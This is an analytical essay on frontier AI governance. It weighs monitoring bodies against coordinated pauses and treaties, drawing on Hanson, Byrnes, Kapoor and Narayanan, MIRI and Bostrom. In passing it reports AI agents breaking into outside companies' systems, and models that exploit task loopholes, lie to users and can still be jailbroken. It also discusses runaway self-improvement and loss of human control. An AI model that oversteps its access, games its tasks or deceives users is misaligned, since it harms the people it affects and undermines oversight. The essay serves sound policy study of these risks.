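# Risk monitoring and coordinated intervention in the governance of advanced AI

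## Watching a risk and acting on it together

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by an expert group led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, sorts the risks into five areas: crime and misuse, false information, failures in critical services such as hospitals and power supply, slow changes in work and schooling, and catastrophes such as the loss of human control over AI systems. Fraud and fabricated news already do harm every day, while evidence about catastrophes comes mainly from tests and expert judgement. No government has the staff or attention to treat all these risks alike, so much of the policy debate is about which risks a small group can monitor and which require governments and companies to act together.

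Monitoring means continuously collecting and assessing evidence about a risk, without the power to restrict anyone. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) distinguish it from measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty about a question. Monitoring repeats measurement over time so that changes show up. For example, the Gender Shades project made a one-off measurement in 2018 when it tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that they worked better for some genders and skin types than others. A government would be monitoring if it ran the same test on each new version.

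A monitoring body is a standing group, public or private, that assesses a risk and publishes its findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a taxpayer-funded government body, is an example in frontier AI. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, and in December 2025 they published a trends report that drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems. Anyone can read the report, but developers are not required to act on it.

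Coordinated intervention means restrictions or emergency measures that several companies or states adopt together because one acting alone would not be enough. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out a detailed scheme for frontier developers. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers are notified and pause related work too, even though their own models have not failed any tests. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and a developer resumes work only once it meets agreed safety thresholds. The scheme would bind every participant, and each would bear its own product delays and lost revenue from a pause.

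### Why restraint needs company

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and, usually, when nobody can stop others from using it. Whiteside (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, repeats the standard example of a lighthouse, whose light warns every passing ship. A published finding about an AI model is similar. Once testers in London publish evidence that a model can carry out a cyberattack in several steps, officials in Nairobi can read and use it too.

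Public goods differ in how many contributors they need. In a review of a book by the economist Barrett, Anomaly (2009) describes the spectrum along which Barrett placed them. At one end are goods that a single country can supply for all, such as a system to deflect an asteroid. At the other are goods that fail if any country stays out, such as the eradication of polio. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (AI Impacts, 2016) includes a table of Barrett's categories, which lists knowledge beside asteroid defence as something one good effort can provide. The table puts bans on nuclear testing under "mutual restraint", where supply depends on countries refraining from something each may have strong reasons to do.

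An example with invented figures shows how monitoring a risk differs from acting on it together. Suppose a report on a danger costs 4 in total and is worth 2 to each of five developers. Any three can split the cost at about 1.3 each and come out ahead, even if the other two refuse to contribute. Now suppose a pause costs each developer 4, and removing the danger is worth 10 to each. The pause works only if all five stop, because one system past the dangerous point threatens everyone. If all stop, each gains 6. If one carries on, the other four each lose 4 and get no protection, while the fifth still faces the danger but gains a lead.

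The outcome then depends on how much the fifth developer values the lead. If it values the lead at more than 6, it will carry on whatever the others do, and only a penalty or a payment will get it to pause. If it values the lead at less than 6, it would rather pause, provided that it trusts the others to pause too, so reliable inspection might be enough. The first, harsher case is a prisoner's dilemma. The news site Axios used that term in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but its description (whoever slows down alone risks defeat) fits both cases. Anthropic has stated that it expects it would slow or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This sounds more like the second case, where the problem is trust, though nobody outside the companies can tell how firm that expectation is.

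In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic also says that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to check on the others. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. A single company can pause immediately, but by Anthropic's account that mostly changes who leads. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which limits agreements among competitors, might prevent even willing companies from pausing together.

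Uncertainty makes agreement harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must together contribute enough to avert a shared catastrophe. When players do not know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Besides warning of a danger, monitoring that locates it more precisely may therefore make restraint easier to agree on.

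Restraint among many countries has worked before. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on non-members once enough countries had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases covered only 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others benefit without cutting their own emissions. Anomaly accepts Barrett's contrast between the two treaties but thinks it incomplete, because the ozone chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes and fossil fuels did not. A frontier developer that gives up a more capable model has no obvious cheap substitute either, so the Montreal Protocol probably makes restraint on AI look easier than it would be.

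Even where one country could pay for monitoring on everyone's behalf, its leaders would rather another country did. Information that is easy to share may also be hard to get. Whittlestone and Clark designed their proposal around public research and commercially available products, and explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal secrets. Anyone who wants to know about unreleased models needs the developer's consent or a legal duty to disclose, and such duties can lapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 American order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and that lapsed after a change of administration. Still, a single refusal to share information leaves monitoring incomplete without undoing the rest of it, whereas a single refusal to join a pause can undo the pause.

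### Warning time and response time

Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the point after which nobody can prevent it. Response time is the time needed to agree on a measure and put it into effect. Monitoring protects people only if

*warning time > response time.*

If the inequality runs the other way, the monitors can be right about everything and still do no more than document the loss.

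The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts, notes that AI capabilities improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) gives some American examples of the time from a bill's proposal to its enactment. A section on systems for countering human trafficking took 435 days, a programme to train government purchasing staff in AI took 445, and a weather-service fellowship that mentions machine learning as a possible research topic took 664. None of these measures restrained a developer. If the first usable sign of a danger came a year before the point of no return, a law that took 435 days to enact would arrive ten weeks too late.

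Legislation is slow, but a company can stop its own training run within days. According to Axios, OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. But the response time that matters here is the time until enough of the important actors have acted, and a quick decision by one of them does not shorten it much if the rest are still negotiating.

Delay can also occur before anyone starts to decide. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots and other machines controlled by general AI models, distinguishes reporting latency (how long information takes to arrive) from institutional response time. The distinction applies to AI generally. A ministry cannot act on a worrying entry in a company's logs until it learns of it, so slow reporting shortens the warning time. Faster lawmaking cannot recover that time, so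 the remedy is a duty to report.

Some harms develop slowly enough for governments to observe them before responding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that labour policy respond to observed job losses, wages and productivity, on the assumption that labour market disruption unfolds over years. For dangerous capabilities, it instead recommends planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Even for jobs, it adds that governments must prepare their response beforehand, because a long warning does little for displaced workers if the support scheme is still being designed when they need it.

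Better monitoring tools can lengthen warning time. Whittlestone and Clark suggest tracking the computing power and data that go into AI development, because growth in these inputs may be visible before any change in what finished systems can do. Preparation can shorten response time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that states need to know well before a danger point who will act, with what authority and with what resources.

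### False alarms and missed warnings

Any arrangement for monitoring a risk and acting on it can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning that leads to burdensome action against a danger that does not exist. A missed warning is a real danger that monitoring reports too late or not at all. A mistaken report that everyone ignores is not a false alarm by this definition, because the burden comes from the action.

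Signals about AI risk are seldom clear enough for officials to avoid both false alarms and late responses. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The World Internet Conference puts its records at about 2,700 for 2024 and about 4,600 for 2025, and says the 2026 count had already passed the 2025 total by the end of August. Some of that growth may reflect more harm, and some may reflect more journalists writing about AI or a change in how the monitor gathers reports. Officials who order emergency measures whenever the count jumps will sometimes be reacting to a change in press coverage, while those who wait until every other explanation is ruled out will sometimes act too late. With evidence of the same quality, changing the threshold for action reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing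 both requires better evidence.

The two errors also do different kinds of damage. Mengesha notes that false positives erode a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while false negatives let harm build up unseen. A run of false alarms can therefore cause a missed warning later, because people have stopped listening. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, describes the same dilemma for lawmakers in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), observing that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, whereas moving too slowly could mean living with a high level of risk.

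*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that, for dangerous capabilities, being caught unprepared is substantially worse than building evaluation facilities that later prove premature. This is persuasive for laboratories and testing staff, which are cheap by the industry's standards, but it does not extend to a needless halt in frontier development. Such a halt could be enormously expensive, since roughly 40% of the American stock market, by Axios' estimate, is tied to expectations about AI.

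### How the two combine

Monitoring can support intervention in more than one way, or it can stand alone. A monitoring body may publish its findings and leave others to decide how to respond, which suits a risk that develops slowly or that nobody yet understands. Whittlestone and Clark describe the usual failure, in which a government funds a measurement body that never quite connects to decision-makers. Such a body lacks an escalation path, a way to pass cases from those who monitor to those who can act.

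A tighter arrangement ties monitoring to a trigger, a finding that sets off a response agreed in advance. In AI, the finding is often that a model has reached a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written such thresholds into their safety policies. As Mengesha points out, these mechanisms remain internal to each company, so one developer's trigger does not oblige its rivals to act. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes closing that gap by making one company's failed test a reason for the others to stop.

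Monitoring can also check compliance with limits already in force. Developers update AI products constantly, so a system that met a legal standard at launch may no longer meet it a few months later, and only repeated testing can show whether it does. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by placing outside evaluators permanently inside frontier companies. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) that these evaluators would have access like that of employees and would verify that a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) but found that companies were granting less than the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This matters for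 any agreement to hold back, because the quality of the checking limits how much participants can trust one another.

People who take AI risk seriously favour three different policies. Some, including the economist Robin Hanson, want a small group to study the danger while everyone else holds off on restrictions until there is something definite to respond to. Others want governments and companies to restrict the most dangerous work now, because by the time the danger is visible it may be too late to organise a response. Still others want to decide now which findings will trigger which measures, but to take those measures only when such a finding arrives.

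Much of the disagreement is about how long before the point of no return a usable warning sign would appear, and how quickly rival companies and states could act once they saw it. Some is about whether those with the power to act would heed a warning, or honour a signed agreement to act at a set trigger, when doing so required large sacrifices. People who agree on all of this can still differ over how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed warning.

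## The case for a small group that keeps watch

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that most work on the dangers of advanced AI comes too early. He explained why in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, and in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 blog post. He told his interviewers that AI will be a large part of the world when it arrives and will at some point deserve a good deal of effort. But he doubts that the effort should come before anyone knows what the systems will look like or how businesses will use them.

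Hanson thinks people should wait by default before working on any future problem, and he expects those who want to start early to show why their problem is an exception. Those who wait know more by the time they act, and they have more to spend, because money invested now pays for far more analysis later. Useful work on future problems also usually starts from a concrete design. The engineers of a nuclear plant go through the plans, ask what would happen if a support gave way or a pipe burst, and change the design if the result would be bad. Most of the failures they imagine never happen, so Hanson accepts that people can usefully study accidents that have not occurred, but he thinks they can rarely do so from an abstract description.

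Hanson gives the example of asking scholars in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war, or for privacy invasions by the police. Founding a field of study to do this would have been absurd, because nobody could have said anything useful for centuries. Hanson argues that people should build a field shortly before they need it. Anyone who wants to build one now therefore has to show that it will be needed in roughly the time it takes to build.

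### Who watches, and for what

Hanson has never argued for having no researchers on the subject. Somebody always has to ask whether the time has come, and asking that competently requires some work on the subject. In a 2019 interview he said "a dozen could be fine". He later distinguished solving actual problems from thinking in general terms about problems that might appear. He expected problem-solving to take nearly all the effort eventually, but thought it should mostly wait until systems exist and go wrong. For the general thinking, he said 100 people would probably be enough and even 10 might be.

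None of these figures comes from a calculation. Hanson was willing to go as high as 100 partly because work on AI risk had raised new questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice. He thought those questions were worth pursuing anyway. The number of researchers bothered him less than the much larger number of people who think about the future and spend most of that time on AI.

The group would need something to measure. Hanson had been studying O*NET, a database that divides American work into about 800 kinds of job. Over 20 years, raters had scored each job from one to five for how automated it was. About 25 ordinary variables predicted half of the variation in those scores, and this pattern had barely changed. When a job became more automated, its wages and employment hardly changed. A break in these patterns would be a sign that something new was happening. Hanson also suggested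 listing hard problems and having experts judge which of them AI could handle so far. Once AI was close, the group would tell everyone else to start building the field.

This is monitoring with a rough trigger, although the response is more research and doesn't require anyone to restrict anything. Hanson conceded that the job data track AI's actual effects and leave out extreme possibilities. That is a serious gap, because a dangerous ability in an unreleased model will not affect employment figures.

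A few watchers are enough only if most AI problems resemble car crashes, which are small and local, so people see many of them before they have to settle on a remedy. Hanson acknowledges that some problems call for earlier action. States sometimes realise that a weapon is possible and that they would all be better off if nobody built it, so a treaty makes sense before the weapon exists. He says the big question about AI risk is what share of AI problems are like this. In 2019 he was "mostly skeptical" that there were big problems that people had to coordinate on ahead of time and that would show no concrete sign of trouble until it was too late.

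*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* gives Hanson's reasons for expecting ordinary safeguards to cope. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm will notice quickly and replace it. An AI that runs a whole company or an army could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but owners already face that danger from human managers and generals, and have ways of dealing with it. Where a loss of control might hurt bystanders, Hanson would require liability insurance. That is reasonable for cars and planes but not for a runaway army, because no insurer could pay for the loss and there might be no survivors to make a claim.

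### One jump or many steps

Much of Hanson's case depends on what he calls lumpiness, meaning whether progress comes in a few large jumps or in many small steps. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it will come in a single jump that is equally likely in any year, the chance for next year is half a percent, which adds up to about 5% over ten years and 22% over fifty. Hanson agrees that half a percent a year is high enough to justify starting now. If progress is steady, the time needed might be 10% more or less than expected, so AI would arrive between 180 and 220 years from now. The chance for next year would then be practically nil, and people would have a very long time to see it coming.

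Even if progress is steady, advanced AI can arrive by surprise if people don't know how far away it is. Hanson's argument therefore needs a second premise, that people can tell roughly how far along they are. If seventy years of research had covered half the distance, nobody should expect the other half to be covered in the next five. He based his estimate of the distance on the views of researchers with long experience across AI, who in 2019 were, as he put it, pretty uniformly saying that they were not close.

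Hanson offered several kinds of evidence that progress is steady. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, so he infers that no field advances mainly by a few great leaps. Studies find that most innovation consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total gain. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, looked like a leap when plotted against time, but Hanson recalled that it was on trend when plotted against the computing power behind it. His 2022 post adds that jumps in narrow areas average out over wider ones, so a sudden leap in mental tasks as a whole would need a bigger breakthrough than a leap in energy or transport.

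The fullest published reply is *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, by the researcher Steven Byrnes. He points out that citations in mathematics follow the same pattern as in other fields, yet mathematics has produced complete surprises. The Poincaré conjecture went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman had built on ideas from the 1980s, but until his proof appeared, nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained. Byrnes is right, because citations record how researchers share out credit, which has little to do with whether outsiders can see a result coming. The locomotive record is better evidence because it tracks the performance of actual machines.

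Even smooth gains in performance can have sudden consequences, as in Hanson's own account of human origins. He thinks that human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, with modest improvements in watching others, copying them and controlling fine movements. Those improvements carried humans past a threshold at which they could accumulate culture, and they then took over the planet. Someone measuring the brains alone would have seen nothing remarkable. Byrnes suggests that AI could cross a similar threshold if one version can make full use of books, software and money when the previous version could not. A monitoring body that tracks only average ability might miss such a change.

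### The forecast of a century

In 2019 Hanson expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. Surveyed researchers typically said 40 or 50 years, but he thought their answers were inconsistent. They put the date when most people would lose their jobs to machines about twice as far away as the date when computers would be able to do nearly everything. He trusted specialists more about their own area, where they could compare the past 20 years' progress with the remaining obstacles. He also noted that earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s each had impressive demonstrations too.

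Recent events have made that forecast less plausible. A mathematician has since used AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, and AI systems are beginning to automate research itself, according to Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026). The article adds that AI still does best where a machine can check the answer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* contrasts AI's success in mathematics with its continuing trouble running a business, and allows that long timelines are still possible. Events have not refuted Hanson, but planning on a century of notice would be reckless.

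Hanson's later writing relies less on when powerful AI will arrive. In the 2022 post he gives no forecast in years and says only that AI, then under 5% of the economy by his reckoning, had quite a long way to go. After chatbots had begun to impress the public, he gave a different reason for his position. Judging by earlier economic transitions, he expected the next great one to take about a decade, which he thought was long enough for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal problems. This argument can still hold if powerful AI arrives within a few years, provided that the change, once it begins, is slow enough to study.

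Other parts of Hanson's argument do depend on human-level AI being a century away. One is the case for saving money to spend later, since at a return of 3% a year a fund grows about nineteenfold in a hundred years but only by about a third in ten. Another is his objection to building a research field now. By his own rule, if human-level AI may be ten years away and a field of trained researchers takes ten years to build, the time to build it is now. The lack of concrete designs is no longer much of an obstacle either, since researchers have real systems to test. Even in 2019, Hanson thought it was a good time to work on existing problems such as hacking and faked videos.

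Neither his case for a permanent core of watchers nor the evidence for steady progress depends on any date, although steadiness helps less when the event is near. With Hanson's 10% margin, steady progress toward something ten years away leaves at least nine years to prepare. If it came in a single jump with the same average wait, the chance of it happening would be about 10% every year, starting with the next.

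### When the remedy takes longer than the warning

Byrnes's most important objection applies even if Hanson is right that progress will be gradual. If making human-level AI safe takes five years longer than building it, the world is in trouble however smoothly the building goes. Byrnes imagines a decade or two in which accidents with uncontrolled AI get worse each year, giving everyone plenty of warning. After each accident people propose fixes, but these either fail or make the AI less useful, so developers carry on with the more powerful designs. Some countries try to regulate, while others persuade themselves that a smarter system will solve the problem.

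Engineers can learn from the car crashes in Hanson's example because they can usually find the cause and fix it. Byrnes doubts that this will hold for AI, since someone can have a misbehaving system in front of them, reproduce the fault every time, and still not know how to fix it. Response time should therefore include the time needed to find a remedy as well as the time needed to agree on it. A dozen watchers could report the danger promptly and accurately, but the report may come too late to help if nobody else has started work on a remedy.

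Byrnes also thinks that chances to make important choices are already passing, because today's research helps determine which kind of AI people end up with. When a dangerous-looking line of research is still decades from success, switching to another is fairly easy. Once working code is on a public website, he writes, "good luck getting the whole world to agree not to run it". So restraint is easiest when there is the least evidence that it is needed. Hanson could reasonably answer that nobody can tell decades ahead which line of research is the dangerous one, just as nobody in the year 1000 could have picked out the dangerous branch of physics. Byrnes lists open problems on which he believes researchers are already making progress. His side of this exchange looks stronger than it did in 2019, because researchers can now experiment on current systems.

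The two camps have not argued with each other much. In *Linkpost: Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a forum discussion of Hanson's 2022 post, one commenter complained that he argues for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk, and so felt little urge to answer him. Hanson, in turn, complained to AI Impacts that people worried about AI had stopped debating their critics once they had funding. He ended the 2022 post by asking readers what he was missing.

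### What early alarms cost

Hanson worries that early warnings will make later ones harder to believe. Enthusiasts have announced for 50 years that space colonies are about to begin, and people have learned to ignore them. If the time for space colonies does come, he expects the world to respond late. People have been predicting the imminent arrival of dangerous robots for even longer. Such warnings reduce credibility even when nobody acts on them. He thinks wording matters because an engineer who says that a pipe could break keeps her reputation if it holds, unlike one who says that it will break soon.

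A small group can more easily control its message. A hundred experts can agree to be careful, Hanson says, but they cannot control what a hundred thousand fans say. His example is computer security, where the experts state their concerns cautiously, are roughly right, and have no excited public joining in. But he adds that most firms have more pressing business and ignore these experts anyway. This rather weakens the case for a small, sober group, which may keep its credibility for decades and still find that nobody does what it recommends.

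Byrnes disputes the charge itself. In nearly everything he reads, people working on AI safety say that nobody knows when human-level AI will come, although he admits that many of them privately expect it within 10 or 20 years. Americans in 2026 do not seem tired of warnings, either. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. These surveys do not show how people would react to a halt that hurt their savings. Still, Hanson's mechanism needs a long quiet period in which the warnings look foolish, and AI has not had one. The danger he describes remains for anyone who predicts a catastrophe by a date that passes without one.

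### Resilience instead of restriction

Some researchers share Hanson's doubts about restriction without expecting AI to progress slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Because their argument relies on delays outside the laboratory, the failure of Hanson's forecast does little to weaken it.

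They also want to spend money that Hanson would save. Their priority is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, whereas Hanson mostly trusts the competition and liability rules already in place.

The policy goes back to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and wanted policymakers to make reducing uncertainty about where AI is heading a leading aim. They argued that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI proved to be an ordinary technology, whose likely harms include inequality. A follow-up, the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary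 Government Intervention*, makes the more practical objection that nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI out of most hands, relies on a single chokepoint and fails if that gives way, while resilience spreads the defences across society.

In one respect this group has built what Hanson asked for. The 2026 essay announces a non-profit research organisation, STABL, that will regularly test whether AI can automate AI research. Its founders want early warning because many forecasts of explosive progress depend on such automation. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' research papers. The tests measure the best models' abilities directly, so they could detect a change long before it appeared in Hanson's employment data.

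The argument from slow adoption works better for some dangers than for others. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before AI changes how it treats patients, but a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers needs only the model. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that resilience is meant to deal with such attacks, and that restricting models will not keep them from criminals for long. But somebody has to strengthen the hospital's defences before the attack, and the follow-up essay concedes that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for this work. It warns that those who do not invest may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Resilience therefore also requires acting before the harm occurs, though it is much easier to organise than a pause, because a hospital that secures its own computers is safer even if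 every other hospital does nothing.

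## The case for acting together before the danger is visible

Resilience helps with harms that people can survive and then repair. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, expect AI to bring other kinds of harm too, including some new weapons that are much cheaper to use than to defend against. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) suggests biological weapons as an example. The researchers' main fear is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They doubt that anyone could stop such a system if its goals conflicted with human survival, so they want governments to halt work towards superintelligence before anyone can show how close it is.

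### When AI improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is mental work, so a machine that did all such work better than people could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, turned this into an argument about timing, notably in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. He compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each split causes an average of slightly less than one further split, but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one.

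Suppose that each unit of improvement lets an AI find another *k* units. One initial unit then leads to a total of

*1 + k + k² + k³ + …*

units, which comes to 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 20 when *k* is 0.95. At *k* = 1 the sum has no limit. A monitoring body that saw *k* rise from 0.9 to 0.95 might report steady progress, and the next rise of the same size would start a runaway. In practice a shortage of chips or electricity would end the growth somewhere, but perhaps far above human level.

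Yudkowsky expected runaway AI self-improvement to happen inside a single project, over weeks or hours. No outsider could then catch up or intervene, so any useful action would have to come before it started, and nobody knows when that would be. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely.

Hanson replied that progress rarely comes in such large jumps, and some who now fear a take-off describe a slower one. Scher and colleagues write of months or a few years. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an 18-month take-off, using a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It runs from AI that can do the engineering work of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Monitors would have plenty to observe in that time, but progress in the model speeds up, so the first half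 takes about 15 months and the second half only three. If Congress moved at the pace of its human-trafficking measure, it would have to begin work on a law within the first four months. The case for early action can therefore hold even if take-off takes longer than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours, although a slower take-off leaves more room for plans that wait for a first sign of danger.

Acting before anyone knows when the danger will arrive gives up a lot if it turns out to be absent or decades away. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo beneficial uses of AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10% figure is a judgement. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences,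 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task.

Even someone who accepts the 10% figure needs to know how much of that risk a halt would remove. A halt with a one-in-five chance of working would cut the risk from 10% to 8%. That reduction would still be very valuable, unless failed halts made matters worse, for example by giving the least careful developer the lead.

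### The Collingridge dilemma

Byrnes's point that restraint is easiest when there is least evidence for it is an instance of a more general dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, firms, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People had rebuilt their cities around the car before they understood what exhaust fumes did to the air.

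Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make a similar argument about AI. They treat it as a complex system, with so many interacting parts that the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from them. New abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, and a flaw in one widely used model can spread to the products built on it. They argue that the case for strong intervention in such a system may weaken over time.

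The value of acting depends both on how likely officials are to be right and on how much their action can still achieve. Waiting improves the evidence but can make action less effective. Closing borders against an epidemic does the most good early on, when officials know least about the disease. Once the disease has spread everywhere, closing them achieves nothing, even if officials understand the disease perfectly by then.

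The comparison somewhat overstates the case for early action. Officials who close a border at least know that a disease exists and that travellers can carry it. Those who regulate AI early may restrict the wrong thing and then find the rule hard to remove. Kolt and colleagues recommend adaptive governance, which means revising rules as evidence comes in, and they warn against detailed rules that try to anticipate every case. But rules that are easy to revise are often easy to scrap as well. The American order of 2023 lasted little more than a year, whereas the European Union's AI Act is difficult to amend.

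Collingridge's own advice was to prefer reversible decisions. Governments can lift a ban on an unreleased model, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. In that respect the dilemma favours caution, provided whoever runs the ban is willing to end it.

### No second try

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People have made aircraft safer largely by studying crashes, but Bostrom pointed out that this kind of trial and error fails when the first error leaves nobody able to learn from it.

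People can still learn from smaller accidents, many of which have involved AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that these lessons will apply to the hardest problems, which they expect to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. They add that developers had not solved even the easier problems by late 2025. Users could still trick models into producing material that developers tried to block, and models still exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users. Developers had studied these faults for years at little risk, which supports Byrnes's doubt that seeing a fault is enough to fix it.

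Bostrom extended the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have first left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have only a limited ability to prevent individuals from committing crimes and to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction.

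His best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Physicists could easily have discovered that nature worked that way. After the discovery, a monitoring body could only have explained why cities were being destroyed, because preventing the attacks would have required measures that were already in place.

Preventing people from making bombs at home would require watching every home. Bostrom sketched how a state might do it. Everyone would wear a device around their neck with cameras and microphones, and officers would step in when software flagged something suspicious. He was describing what safety might require in a world where people could make such bombs, and he acknowledged that the same system could sustain a tyranny. That risk is a serious objection, because a permanent global tyranny might count as an existential catastrophe under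 Bostrom's own definition.

AI does not yet call for surveillance of that kind. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised and expensive chips, so inspectors can watch data centres rather than homes. But the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them might not work and would be wrong in any case. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training, partly so that nobody ever has reason to inspect people's homes.

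### Limits, halts and bans

People who accept these arguments have turned them into several concrete plans. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) sets out proposals first made for Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. MIRI's researchers published their draft treaty two years after the summit. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describe its terms. All three plans use the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as a rough measure of how powerful the model could be.

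| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All developers in the states that sign, except one international laboratory | All states that join, led by the United States and China, and everyone within their borders | People and companies under American law |
| What they may not do | Train above 10²⁴ operations, or above a lower limit without evidence of safety | Train above 10²⁴ operations, train above 10²² without approval and monitoring, or do research that advances toward superintelligence | Build superintelligence, ever; train, modify or fine-tune systems of 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department is staffed and has set safety rules |
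| How officials would check | Government inspectors audit safety tests and monitor large data centres | Inspectors and intelligence agencies find and monitor chips, interview researchers and hear from whistleblowers | The department monitors development and inspects powerful models before release |

Miotti's main complaint about company safety policies is that they let development continue until testers show that a model is dangerous. He would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that the model is safe, as the builder of a nuclear reactor must. But he also says AI experts do not know how to show this, so in practice his rule would halt all work above the lower limit until the science improved.

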